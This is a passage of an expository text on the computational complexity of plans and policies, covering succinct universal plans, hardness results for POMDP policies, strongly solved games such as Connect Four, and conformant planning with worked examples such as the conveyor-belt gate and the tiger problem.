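Suppose this problem had a succinct universal plan for every $n$. Anyone could solve a puzzle by starting in the right state and following the plan until it ended in success or failure. One object of polynomial size would quickly solve all of the exponentially many puzzles with $n$ variables. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that if such objects exist for all $n$, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

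The theorem doesn't depend on gates or any other notation, so it also applies to Schoppers's variables, as Jonsson and Bäckström point out. In the problems used in the proof, a rule that finds the right next step from every possible start has no short form. The problems are otherwise simple. The agent sees everything, each action has one result, and when a solution exists, it is a short list of steps that someone who knew the starting state could check in an afternoon.

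Blockhead does not contradict this, because the theorem is about the worst case and block stacking is an easy case. Block stacking becomes hard if the agent has to use as few moves as possible. Jonsson and Bäckström report that Bart Selman proved in 1994, under much the same assumption, that for some block-stacking goals no succinct universal plan produces the shortest solution. Blockhead avoids this difficulty by putting everything in its way on the table, which may take more moves than necessary. So whether a succinct universal plan exists can depend on how good its solutions have to be. If a planner can find shortest plans in polynomial time for some class of problems, that class has succinct universal plans.

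Two possible ways to keep universal plans small remained: giving them memory and letting them make random choices. Chapman had stressed memory. Selman had looked briefly at universal plans that remember earlier states, but Jonsson and Bäckström call his results "not encouraging". *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) lets plans make random choices and changes the definition of completeness to allow for them. This doesn't give succinct plans for every problem, but it does for a restricted class of problems that is PSPACE-complete, and so as hard as planning in general. The paper also introduces a randomized planner, Stocplan, and compares it with an established one, Graphplan. Neither was consistently faster, and no single feature of a problem reliably predicted how well Stocplan would do.

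### The sizes of solved games

Researchers have computed complete strategies for some board games, so we can see how large they are. Each player sees the whole board, and the opponent's moves serve as observations. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) describes the usual levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins from the starting position but may not show how. In Hex, for example, a short proof shows that the first player can win. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the start. A strong solution gives the best play from every position reachable by legal moves, so it is a universal plan for the game.

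*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists checkers (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2007) and Othello (Takizawa, 2023) as well-known games with weak solutions, and itself strongly solves the one-player tile-sliding puzzle 2048 on a 4-by-3 board. The difference between weak and strong solutions matters to someone who has to trust a strategy because, as Takizawa points out, a weak solution carries no guarantee about positions that arise after arbitrary departures from the best line.

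He proposes a level in between, where the solution covers every position that can arise when either player follows the strategy and the other may do anything. It leaves out positions that occur only if both players depart from the strategy, just as a policy tree can leave out histories in which the agent departs from its own policy. If each player makes ten moves and always has four options, there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to play the game, but only $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 if one player's choices are fixed.

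Takizawa tried this on 6 by 6 Othello. An attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after more than four trillion, but the in-between solution was feasible. His Connect Four solution at this level was thousands of times smaller than a published strong solution, although he had the correct values available to guide the search. He also distinguishes between two files that such a project can produce. The "solution artifact" holds the values and moves that a player needs. The "proof certificate" holds whatever another person needs to verify them, including the reasoning about moves that the strategy rejects. An approved plan would need both, and the solution artifact can be much smaller than the proof certificate.

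Connect Four is the best documented case of a complete table. Two players drop discs into a board of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. Allen solved the game in 1988 by describing winning strategies, and Allis did so independently 15 days later. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) reports the first table of every position, which took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory. The table records whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, and takes up 89.6 GB.

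The table is a set of binary decision diagrams, which store many positions together by sharing whatever they have in common. Böck's counts for smaller boards show how much this saves:

| Board | Positions | Most diagram nodes in memory while counting them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 869 | 4,567 |
| 4 × 4 | 161,029 | 17,799 |
| 5 × 5 | 69,763,700 | 1,230,084 |
| 6 × 6 | 69,173,028,785 | 61,634,539 |

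The standard board falls between the last row of the table and the 7 by 7 board, which has 161,965,120,344,045 positions. Sharing helps more as the board grows, from about nine positions per node on the 4 by 4 board to more than a thousand on the 6 by 6 board. The number of nodes still grows about 69-fold from the 4 by 4 board to the 5 by 5 board, and about 50-fold from there to the 6 by 6 board. Edelkamp and Kissmann proved in 2011 that, with the usual way of describing a position, this growth is exponential in the smaller side of the board. Böck used a more compact description, with one yes-or-no variable per square instead of two. This cut the diagram of all positions on the standard board from about 95 million nodes to 60 million, and the full solution fit into memory only with this version.

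Böck checked the result against earlier work, but nobody checked it by reading through it. His program gives the same counts of positions as earlier work by Tromp, the same solution for the 6 by 6 board as Edelkamp and colleagues, and the same results as their partial solution of the standard board. These comparisons are good checks against programming errors because other people wrote the earlier programs, but many positions in the middle of the game had no earlier results to compare with.

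The same game also illustrates Schoppers's trade of space for time. Böck's search program takes 9.2 seconds with the table, and 128 seconds without it, to confirm that the first player can win on the 41st move of the game by starting in the centre. Most of the 89.6 GB saves about two minutes on the hardest question, so a player who can wait needs only the program and the rules.

Stored tables are even less useful for smaller games, because a program can compute the moves quickly. Collapsi, a two-player game, starts from one of 15,765,750 deals. According to *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025), a program finds a perfect move in any position in about 0.4 milliseconds and solved every deal in 92 minutes on 20 cores. Anyone can check the result by rerunning the published program, but a person who reads the program will not learn which move it will choose.

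Some games have solutions short enough to remember. In Treblecross, two players take turns placing a token on a strip of squares. Nobody may make three in a row, and a player who cannot move loses. *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (2026) explains that the winner on an empty strip depends only on the last digit of its length. If the digit is 0, 2, 3, 6 or 9, the second player wins, and otherwise the first player does. On three squares, for example, each player places one token and the first player then has no legal move. The proof also gives a way to win, because one player can always keep the game within a class of positions whose outcomes are known. The researchers also looked for a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, that would give the winner from every position, not just an empty strip. Their algorithm didn't produce one, and its growth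 suggests that none exists. So the contingent plan for an empty strip has a short form, but a universal plan for every position probably has none of this type.

Researchers have so far not found a short description of that kind for chess endgames. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes game-playing neural networks that researchers built by hand. They confirmed the networks' play in every position of six small games. For two chess endgames, a computer had found the best play in every position by working backwards from finished games, so the researchers could compare their network with it. But they did not manage to compress that solution into a circuit that a person could derive. On two games with standard-sized boards, their networks, which choose moves without looking ahead, lost to opponents that do look ahead, at every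 depth tested. This fits Ginsberg's view that an agent has to think as it goes, although the failure of one construction method doesn't rule out a short solution.

In all these games, both players see the whole position. In card games such as poker, they don't. At the start of a two-player game of hold'em, each player has two private cards, so the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs, and a player has to use the same strategy against all of them. Solvers therefore look for strategies near a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* says that the usual method, counterfactual regret minimization, stores values for each information state, the set of situations that the player cannot tell apart. The number of these sets again makes storage a problem.

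## Why no short notation exists for all good policies

In each round of an $n$-round game, an agent sees a bit, 0 or 1, and replies with a bit. It wins if every reply is the opposite of the bit it saw. The policy tree has $2^n$ branches, one for each sequence of bits, so a 20-round game has 1,048,576 branches with 2,097,150 replies on them. Yet the policy fits on one line: "answer each bit with its opposite". A large tree therefore doesn't prove that a policy has no short description, and that claim needs a separate theorem.

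Ginsberg's counting argument does not prove that no short notation exists for all good policies, because most universal plans are not the best plan for any problem that someone could write down. The theorem also has to limit the time needed to use a policy. Otherwise "run a planner on this model", followed by the model, would always count as a short description, as Jonsson and Bäckström noted for universal plans.

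### Succinct policies

Golowich and colleagues define exactly what makes a policy for a POMDP succinct, in the sense that Jonsson and Bäckström used for universal plans. Their definition involves one program $T$, which runs in polynomial time and serves all POMDPs. Optimal policies have succinct descriptions if, for every POMDP $M$, there is a string $d(M)$ of polynomial length such that

$$T(d(M), h) = \pi(h) \quad \text{for every history } h,$$

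where $\pi$ is an optimal policy for $M$.

The definition allows any notation. The string could be a list of rules, a diagram, a piece of software or the weights of a neural network, and $T$ would be the program that interprets it. In the opposite-bit game, the string could be the one-line rule, and $T$ would flip the last bit in the history. The definition also doesn't limit how much computation it takes to find the string. A designer could spend centuries of computing time on each POMDP, as long as the resulting string is short and the agent can use it quickly.

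### From a logic game to a POMDP

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that some POMDPs probably have no succinct optimal policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis start from quantified Boolean formulas, which are logic puzzles in the form of a game. Here is a small one:

*For every $x$ there is a $y$ such that ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$).*

Each bracket is a clause, and both clauses hold exactly when $y$ is the opposite of $x$. The formula is true because every $x$ has an opposite, and it describes one round of the opposite-bit game. If we swap the order, to "there is a $y$ such that for every $x$ …", the formula becomes false, because the player has to choose $y$ before seeing $x$. Formulas can alternate between "for every" and "there is" any number of times, and deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete.

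Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turn each formula into a POMDP that works as follows:

1. The process starts by drawing one of the $m$ clauses at random. The agent never learns which.
2. The process goes through the variables in order. At a "there is" variable, the agent's action sets the value. At a "for every" variable, a fair coin sets it, and the agent observes the result.
3. The hidden state records whether the drawn clause has come true yet, which happens as soon as one of its conditions holds.
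4. After the last variable, the agent pays a cost of 1 if the drawn clause has not come true. Otherwise it pays nothing.

The model stays small because each state records only the drawn clause, whether it has come true, the current variable and that variable's value. For 20 rounds of the opposite-bit game, the formula has 40 variables and 40 clauses, and the POMDP has fewer than 10,000 states. A model that stored the values of all 40 variables would need more than a trillion states. The agent has to remember the earlier values, and its best action may depend on all of them.

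Because the agent doesn't know which clause the process drew, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by making every clause true. For example, the formula "there is a $y$ such that ($y$) and (not $y$)" is false. An agent that knew the drawn clause could always avoid the penalty by setting $y$ to satisfy that clause, but an agent that doesn't know it is penalized half the time. Rintanen's proof used the same device, tracking one tape cell without revealing which one.

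The agent can achieve an expected cost of zero exactly when the formula is true. If it is true, the agent has a way of choosing its variables that makes every clause true however the coins land, so it never pays. If the formula is false, then for every policy there is some series of coin flips that leaves some clause unsatisfied. The process draws that clause with probability $1/m$. If $u$ of the variables depend on coins, that series of flips comes up with probability $1/2^u$. The expected cost is therefore at least

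$$\frac{1}{m \cdot 2^u}.$$

In the small formula with the order swapped, $m = 2$ and $u = 1$, which gives 1/4. This is also the exact cost, because whichever $y$ the agent chooses, one value of $x$ makes one of the two clauses fail.

### What short policies for every POMDP would imply

So far this shows only that optimal policies are hard to find. Their length comes into it in the corollary that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis drew from the proof. Suppose that every POMDP had a succinct optimal policy, which the program $T$ could read. Anyone who wanted to know whether a formula is true could then ask:

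*Is there a short string $d$ such that, for every clause and every series of coin flips, an agent following $T(d, \cdot)$ makes that clause true?*

If the formula is true, an optimal policy for its POMDP has zero cost. By assumption, this policy has a short description, which passes the test. If the formula is false, every policy fails for some clause and some series of flips, so no string passes. Testing one clause and one series of flips is quick because it takes a single simulated run with one call to $T$ for each action.

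The question therefore has the form "is there a short X such that, for every short Y, a quick check succeeds?", which defines $\Sigma_2^P$. Since every PSPACE problem translates into a quantified formula, PSPACE would equal $\Sigma_2^P$. How hard the string is to find makes no difference, because the question is only whether a suitable one exists. The obstacle therefore remains, in the words of the paper's abstract, "even if an arbitrary amount of precomputation is allowed".

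A short description of the policy would reduce a formula with a hundred alternations to a question with two, because a policy contains all the agent's replies at once. In the game, the agent chooses its fiftieth value only after seeing the earlier coins. With a short description, someone could specify all the replies at the start, before any coin is flipped.

### Policies that are only nearly optimal

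The proof depends on very small differences in cost. In the POMDP for the 20-round opposite-bit game, a policy that errs only on the last bit of one of the 1,048,576 branches fails one of the 40 clauses on that branch, so its expected cost is about one in 42 million. Few reviewers would reject a plan for so small a cost. Golowich and colleagues point out that the 1987 proof shows only that it is hard to come within an exponentially small margin of the optimum.

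In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best achievable value to within some fixed percentage, for every POMDP with non-negative rewards and a horizon equal to its number of states, only if P = PSPACE. Their proof uses a theorem by Adi Shamir that lets any PSPACE problem be rewritten as a game against random moves that the player either wins almost always or loses almost always.

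Drawing a single clause no longer works, because a false formula might fail in only one clause out of thousands. The process therefore has to go through the whole formula. Its states still have no room for the values of all the variables, so it asks the agent to repeat them, and the agent might lie. To discourage this, the process starts by picking one variable and a value for it and keeping both hidden. The round then runs in two stages:

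- In the first stage, the agent and the coins set the variables in order. If the hidden variable gets a value other than the hidden one, the round ends without reward. This happens half the time.
- In the second stage, the process goes through the formula clause by clause and asks the agent for each variable's value again. If the formula comes out true, the agent earns 2. If the agent contradicts the hidden value, it earns nothing more in this or any later round.

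An agent that lies about one of $n$ variables in the second stage has a 1 in $n$ chance of losing all later rewards. It can expect to lie for about $n$ rounds before this happens, at 2 points each, so lying can add at most about $2n$ points, however many rounds there are. Over $k$ rounds, the best policy earns more than $k(1-2^{-c})$ if the player can win the game and at most $k \cdot 2^{-c} + 2n$ otherwise, where $c$ is a constant that sets how clear-cut the game is. With 100 variables, $c = 10$ and 1,000 rounds, these limits are 999 and 201. Even an estimate of the best policy's value that is up to four times too low would distinguish the two cases.

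This result concerns the time needed to compute a value, and Golowich and colleagues turned it into a statement about length. In their theorem, rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and a policy is near-optimal if its total expected reward is within a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. The margin can be any constant, because more rounds widen the difference between the two cases.

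Suppose again that every POMDP has a near-optimal policy that a short string can describe. Such a policy may fail on some series of coin flips, so a checker can't require it to succeed on all of them. Golowich and colleagues use sampling instead. Lusena and colleagues' construction turns a formula into a POMDP whose best value is at least $p$ if the formula is true and below $p - 3\varepsilon$ if it is false. Given a formula and a string, the checker simulates many runs of the policy the string describes, averages the rewards and accepts if the average is at least $p - 2\varepsilon$. A near-optimal policy for a true formula is worth at least $p - \varepsilon$, and no policy for a false one reaches $p - 3\varepsilon$, so the checker decides correctly at least two thirds of the time. Every true PSPACE statement would then have a short proof that a randomized algorithm could check quickly.

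Unless the exponential hierarchy collapses to its second level, near-optimal policies cannot all have descriptions that a program can use quickly, even if the descriptions can be quasi-polynomially long. A length is quasi-polynomial if it grows like $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$. When $c$ is above 1, this is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024 and $c = 2$, it gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, while $2^{1024}$ is about $10^{308}$. Accepting slightly worse plans therefore doesn't make short descriptions available in general.

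### Problems in which nothing is hidden

When the agent sees the state, its policy can be written as a table with one action for each state. This table is succinct if the model also lists its states in a table, but not if the model describes them by features, because a few features can describe a very large number of states.

Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, shows that a cleverer notation cannot always make a good policy short. He considers fully observed problems in which logic circuits compute the transition probabilities and the rewards. Such problems were known to be hard to solve, but he stresses that this difficulty alone does not determine how long the solutions are. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, yet the answer for each program is a single bit.

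His proof uses a betting problem about the 3SAT puzzles from Jonsson and Bäckström's proof, with $n$ variables and $m = 8n^3$ clauses:

1. The agent repeats one action $3m$ times. Each time, a randomly chosen condition, such as "$x_4$ is false", joins a list that the agent can see. Every three conditions make up a clause.
2. The agent bets that the resulting puzzle has a solution, or that it has none.
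3. Coin flips then set all $n$ variables. A bet on "no solution" always pays 2. A bet on "solution" pays $2^{n+1}$ if the random values happen to solve the puzzle and 1 if they don't.

Ten variables can be set in 1,024 ways. If exactly one of these solves the puzzle, a bet on "solution" earns $1023/1024 + 2048/1024$, or about 3, on average. If none does, it earns 1. The agent should therefore bet on "solution" exactly when one exists. An optimal policy has to get this right for every puzzle with $n$ variables, so a succinct one would be a small, fast device that tells whether each one has a solution. By the Karp–Lipton theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, the same conclusion Jonsson and Bäckström reached for universal plans.

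However, Liberatore's theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, and in this problem the one-line policy "always bet on no solution" does almost as well as an optimal one. Any given setting of the variables makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so with ten variables and 8,000 clauses, the chance that some setting solves the puzzle is below $10^{-460}$.

Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, had already proved a result without this loophole, independently of Liberatore's 2002 paper on the size of such policies. Their problems come from Arthur–Merlin games, in which a verifier with a coin and limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power about a statement. Some prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, but every prover almost certainly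 fails when the statement is false. Complexity theorists had shown by the early 1990s that every PSPACE problem has such a game.

In Allender and colleagues' planning problem, the agent plays the prover. The state is the complete memory of the verifier's program, and the agent sees all of it. At some steps, the agent sends the verifier a 0 or a 1. At other steps, the program flips a coin or carries out one step of its computation. The agent earns a reward only if the verifier accepts, so the value of the best policy is the highest probability with which any prover can convince the verifier. The problem has a very simple description because each feature of the next state depends on only a few features of the present one.

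Suppose a small circuit could choose the agent's actions even moderately well. Then anyone could test whether the statement is true by running the verifier against the circuit many times and checking whether the verifier ever accepts. A circuit that earned a thousandth of the best possible reward would be good enough, since if the statement were true, the verifier would very probably accept at least once in a few thousand games. All PSPACE problems would then have circuits of polynomial size, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

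Allender and colleagues contrast this with colouring a map-like graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Such a colouring can be very hard to find, but writing it down takes only one colour per point. Their planning problems have no short answer to find or look up.

### How far the theorems reach

The four results depend on different assumptions. In the table, "P/poly" is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length.

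| Result | What the agent sees | What some problems lack | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis | part of the state | an optimal policy of polynomial length | PSPACE ≠ $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| Golowich and colleagues | part of the state | a policy within a fixed margin of optimal, even of quasi-polynomial length | the exponential hierarchy does not collapse |
| Liberatore | everything | an optimal policy of polynomial length | NP is not in P/poly |
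| Allender and colleagues | everything | a policy within a polynomial factor of optimal, of polynomial length | PSPACE is not in P/poly |

Allender and colleagues' assumption is safer than Liberatore's, because PSPACE contains NP. If small circuits cannot solve all NP problems, they cannot solve all PSPACE problems either.

Proving without complexity assumptions that some POMDPs with modest horizons lack a succinct optimal policy would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which is still an open question. If P were equal to PSPACE, an agent could store the model and compute its best next action in polynomial time at every step, so every such POMDP would have a succinct optimal policy.

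Unconditional results exist for restricted notations. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) describes fully observed problems whose rules can be computed by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth. Constant depth means that the number of layers of gates stays fixed however large the problem is. But constant-depth circuits need exponential size to compute the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. The proof uses the majority function, which tells whether most of a list of bits are 1. A majority is easy to compute by counting, so the result shows a weakness of shallow circuits, not that the problems lack a simple solution. The conditional theorems are more useful to a reviewer because they apply to every notation that a computer can use quickly.

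The theorems are also about the worst case. Lusena and colleagues say that fast algorithms may come close to the optimum on many POMDPs, and that only a guarantee for all of them is out of reach. Golowich and colleagues started by criticizing the problems used in the 1987 proofs. In the simpler one, which shows that planning without observations is NP-hard, the agent learns nothing about the hidden state. In the other, described above, it never learns which clause the process drew. Real sensors usually provide some information about what they measure, and Golowich and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies have quasi-polynomial descriptions if the observations at every step are informative enough.

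But hard cases can be common. Allender and colleagues note that they can choose their problems so that every policy written as a small circuit does very badly from a substantial share of the starting states. A reviewer who tested such a policy from random starting states would soon see it fail. However, these problems encode computations that theorists chose for their difficulty, and nobody has shown that planning for a warehouse or a hospital resembles them.

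If their assumptions hold, the POMDP theorems imply that for every program $T$ and every polynomial limit on length, infinitely many POMDPs have no good policy that can be written for $T$ within the limit. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a programmer could build their policies into $T$. The theorems don't identify any particular POMDP without a short policy, because "polynomial length" is defined only for a growing series of problems, and any single problem has some policy of a definite size. Someone reviewing one plan therefore can't tell from the theorems whether it has a short form, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

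Finally, the theorems limit length and speed in combination. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) states the corresponding result for universal plans, that reactive plans in general cannot be compact, efficient and correct all at once. A complete table is efficient and correct but not compact. Solving the model afresh at every step keeps the plan compact and correct, but is inefficient.

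To keep a policy both compact and efficient, a designer can fix a maximum length and look for the best policy that fits. Liberatore found that, for problems with compact descriptions, this limit makes the search somewhat easier in the worst case. On some problems, however, the best policy within the limit earns less reward than a longer one would. A short policy can also be hard to evaluate, because its expected reward is a sum over exponentially many possible runs. Liberatore showed that deciding whether this reward exceeds a given number is as hard as deciding whether at least half of all settings of a logical formula's variables make it true.

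## Conformant plans, which never branch

A planner can avoid the exponential tree by leaving out branches. A conformant plan is a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state without using any observations. If an action can have several results, the list has to work for each of them.

Someone who cannot see a marble in a covered rectangular tray can still move it to a known corner. Tilting the tray to the left brings the marble against the left wall, and then tilting it forwards brings the marble to the far left corner. These two tilts work wherever the marble started. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, wrote a planner that finds such tilts for flat objects that start in a random orientation. For some objects, the tilts completely determine the final orientation. They ran the plans with a tray on an industrial robot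 arm and reported that "sometimes the programs work". The planner relied on a simple model of how objects slide, and a robot without sensors can't notice when a real object behaves differently.

### How the set of possible states shrinks

*Between primitive and 2-transitive* (2015) describes parts that arrive on a conveyor belt in any of four orientations and have to leave in the same one. Suppose one machine turns every part a quarter turn clockwise. Another, a gate, turns a part that faces north to the east and lets all other parts through unchanged. The following plan works for every part:

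| Step | Action | Directions the part may now face |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | north, east, south, west |
| 1 | gate | east, south, west |
| 2 | turn | south, west, north |
| 3 | turn | west, north, east |
| 4 | turn | north, east, south |
| 5 | gate | east, south |
| 6 | turn | south, west |
| 7 | turn | west, north |
| 8 | turn | north, east |
| 9 | gate | east |

Only the gate reduces the number of possibilities. The turns in between move two of the remaining possibilities to north and east, where the gate can merge them. According to *Synchronizing Times for k-sets in Automata* (2020), no shorter sequence works for a four-state system of this kind.

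The gate's effect depends on which way the part faces, so the plan contains a conditional even though it has no branches. Erdmann and Mason make this point about tray tilting, where the mechanics replace decisions that would otherwise depend on sensors. To judge a conformant plan, a reader therefore has to know what each action does in every state where the agent might take it.

### Easy to read, harder to check

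Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, give a small example. A robot has to move an object to place C, and the object starts at either A or B. Trying to pick up an object that isn't there does nothing, and neither does putting down an object that the robot isn't holding. If the robot tries to pick something up while its hand is full, it drops what it holds at that place. A four-step plan works:

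| Action | If the object started at A | If the object started at B |
|---|---|---|
| start | at A | at B |
| pick up at A | in the hand | at B |
| put down at C | at C | at B |
| pick up at B | at C | in the hand |
| put down at C | at C | at C |

The first "put down at C" is necessary even though the plan ends with the same action. Without it, an object from A would still be in the hand when the robot tried to pick up at B. The robot would drop the object at B, and the final action would do nothing.

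Here a reader has only two cases to check. With 30 unknown yes-or-no facts, there can be more than a billion starting states, and a conformant plan must work in all of them. Palacios and Geffner note that checking remains hard even for plans of polynomial length.

Finding the plan is hard even when checking it is easy. Planning without observations is NP-complete over a limited number of steps, and the clause-drawing POMDP from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows why. If there are no coins, the agent sets all the variables itself, and it can be sure of avoiding any penalty only if its settings make every clause true. For 100 variables, the plan is a list of 100 values, which a patient person could check clause by clause, but finding those values may take exponential time.

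This result assumes that the model lists its states in a table. If yes-or-no variables describe the states instead, there may be too many states for a checker to go through, and the problem becomes much harder.

Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is then EXPSPACE-complete. They started from the EXPSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether an expression that describes a set of strings covers every possible string. For example, "two a's or two b's, twice over" describes aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. Because the number of repetitions can be written in digits, a short expression can describe very long strings.

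Haslum and Jonsson turn each expression into a simple machine that reads a string letter by letter and can accept exactly the strings the expression covers. The planning problem has one action for each letter, and its hidden state is the state of the machine. The machine can sometimes move in several ways, and the goal is for it to end in a non-accepting state whichever way it moves. A conformant plan is therefore a string that the expression does not cover, and one exists exactly when the expression misses some string. Rintanen proves the same level of difficulty even when every action has only one possible result.

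### How long the shortest plan can be

When a table lists the $n$ states, a plan for sorting parts like those on the conveyor belt doesn't have to be very long. A planner can take any two states the part may be in and find a sequence of actions that leads from both to the same state. This sequence needs at most $n(n-1)/2$ steps, because there are only that many pairs to pass through. The planner then applies the sequence to the whole set of possible states and repeats with two of the states that are left. After at most $n-1$ rounds, only one state is possible.

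The true limit is unknown. A family of systems like the conveyor belt needs $(n-1)^2$ steps, or nine for four states, and Černý conjectured that no system needs more. The best proven limit, according to *Synchronizing Automata* (2026), is about $0.1654n^3$. For 100 states, the conjectured limit is 9,801 steps and the proven limit is roughly 165,000. Most systems need far fewer. *Between primitive and 2-transitive* cites Nicaud's proof that a sequence not much longer than $n$ is very likely to be enough for a random system. *Tilt Automata* (2026) reports that programs can find the shortest sequences for systems with more than 500 states. All these figures assume that every state is possible at the start, that each action has one result, and that the plan may end in any state as long as it is certain which.

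Haslum and Jonsson show that when $n$ yes-or-no variables describe the states, the shortest plan has at most $2^{2^n}$ steps, one for each set of possible states. This limit holds because a plan that returns to an earlier set can leave out the steps in between. For six variables, the limit is about 18 quintillion steps.

Some problems need plans of doubly exponential length, because the plans in Rintanen's proof have to carry out tape computations that can run for that many steps. A conformant plan can therefore be far too long to read, even though it has no branches.

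Restricting the problem shortens the plans. Haslum and Jonsson prove that if each action has one result and changes the same variables in the same way in every state, the shortest plan is at most exponentially long and deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. A planner can also consider only plans of at most polynomial length, which lowers the complexity of the problem to $\Sigma_2^P$.

### How planners find conformant plans

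One method is to search over belief states. The planner starts from the set of possible starting states, works out which set each action would lead to, and looks for a path to a set in which every state satisfies the goal. The conveyor-belt example has 15 nonempty sets of directions, and the plan passes through ten of them. In larger problems, the planner needs a compact way to store the sets and a good estimate of how far each one is from the goal. Palacios and Geffner report that researchers have had more trouble with the estimates.

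They avoid both difficulties by turning the problem into one without uncertainty. Each cell in the table for moving the object becomes an ordinary fact, such as "if the object started at A, it is now in the hand". These facts are either true or false, so a planner built for fully known worlds can work with them. The translation also changes the actions:

- If an action makes something true in the original problem, it makes it true in every column where its conditions hold.
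- If an action might make a fact in some column untrue, the planner deletes that fact.
- A new "merge" action concludes that the object is at C once this is true in every column.

The planner looks for a list of actions after which the goal is known to be true. Removing the merge actions from that list leaves a conformant plan.

The translation finds every conformant plan if it has one column for each starting state, but the number of columns can be exponential. Often the planner can treat each uncertainty separately. Suppose ten packages are each in one of ten places. There are ten billion starting states, but whether the first package arrives depends only on where that package started, so ten columns for each package are enough, or 100 in total.

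Palacios and Geffner measure this by the conformant width, which is roughly the number of separate uncertainties the planner has to combine to be sure of a single goal or precondition. The translation takes time exponential in the width but polynomial in everything else. Ten of the 15 families of test problems they list have width 1, including the package problem. The width is larger when uncertainties interact. If a robot has to collect $m$ objects from unknown places with a gripper that holds one at a time, the width is $m$, because whether its hand is empty depends on where every object was.

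A small width also makes a plan easier to check. Suppose an agent has 20 keys, at least one of which opens a door. There are 1,048,575 combinations of working keys. But a plan that works when only one key fits also works when others fit, so a reviewer has to check only the 20 cases with a single working key. Palacios and Geffner prove that if the width is bounded, checking a polynomial number of starting states is always enough.

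Their planner T0, which uses the compact translation, performed best among the conformant planners in a 2006 competition. They also tested the version with one column per starting state. It ran out of memory on a problem with about a million starting states, for which a rival planner found a 39-step plan almost at once, but it did well when there were few. In one test, an agent starts in one of the four corners of a 116-by-116 grid and has to reach the centre without knowing where it is. This version found a plan in under ten minutes, while two rivals had found none after two hours.

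That plan has 3,652 steps, but 344 are enough. The agent can move 115 steps left and 115 down, which brings it to the bottom left corner from anywhere, then 57 right and 57 up. This short plan takes one sentence to describe and is easy to verify. A reviewer who received the planner's version would have to follow more than ten times as many steps.

### The price of ignoring observations

In the tiger problem, a plan without branches cannot use the sounds, so the agent's belief stays at 0.5, where opening either door gives an average reward of −45. Listening gives a reward of −1 and helps only by avoiding opening a door. The best three-step conformant plan is therefore to listen three times, for a total reward of −3.

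The seven-node policy tree earns 2.72. The first two sounds are both correct with probability $0.85^2 = 0.7225$, both wrong with probability $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and otherwise disagree, so the average total is

$$-2 + 0.7225 \times 10 - 0.0225 \times 100 - 0.255 \times 1 = 2.72.$$

Ignoring observations lowers the best expected score by 5.72 points. It can never raise that score, because a list of actions is also a tree, one with the same action at every node of a given step. Of the 2,187 three-step trees for the tiger problem, 27 are lists.

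With a horizon of two steps, giving up branching loses no value. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the best tree has the agent listen twice regardless of the observations, so it is already a list of actions, with a value of −2. In general, giving up branching loses no value whenever there is an optimal tree in which the action at each step doesn't depend on the observations.

If only reaching the goal matters, a conformant plan may be as good as a tree but slower. One of Palacios and Geffner's test problems is a safe with 100 possible combinations, and the conformant plan tries all of them. If every combination were equally likely, an agent that could see the safe open would stop after 50.5 attempts on average.

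The plan works because a wrong combination does no harm. If a wrong attempt jammed the safe permanently, no conformant plan would exist, although an agent that could read the combination on a note could still open it. Similarly, in the tiger problem, an agent with perfect hearing could listen once and know which door is safe to open, but any fixed list of actions that opens a door might open the one with the tiger behind it.

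*Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) illustrates the choice with Mastermind, a game in which a player tries to work out a secret colour code from the answers to a series of guesses. Players normally choose each guess after seeing the earlier answers, so their strategy is a tree. But with three positions and three colours, a fixed list of three guesses is enough to identify any of the 27 codes once the player has all the answers.

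Bonet orders plans by how many branch points they may contain. A conformant plan has none and is simple to store and carry out, while a contingent plan may have any number. In between are plans with at most one branch point, at most two, and so on. Some problems that have no conformant plan can be solved by a plan with one branch point.

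## Branching only where failure is likely

If a plan may have only a few branch points, the planner has to decide where to put them. An obvious choice is wherever the plan is most likely to go wrong. Take a plan of ten steps that must all succeed. Two of them fail 20% of the time and the other eight fail 1% of the time, and no failure makes another more or less likely. The whole plan succeeds with probability

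$$0.8^2 \times 0.99^8 \approx 0.59.$$

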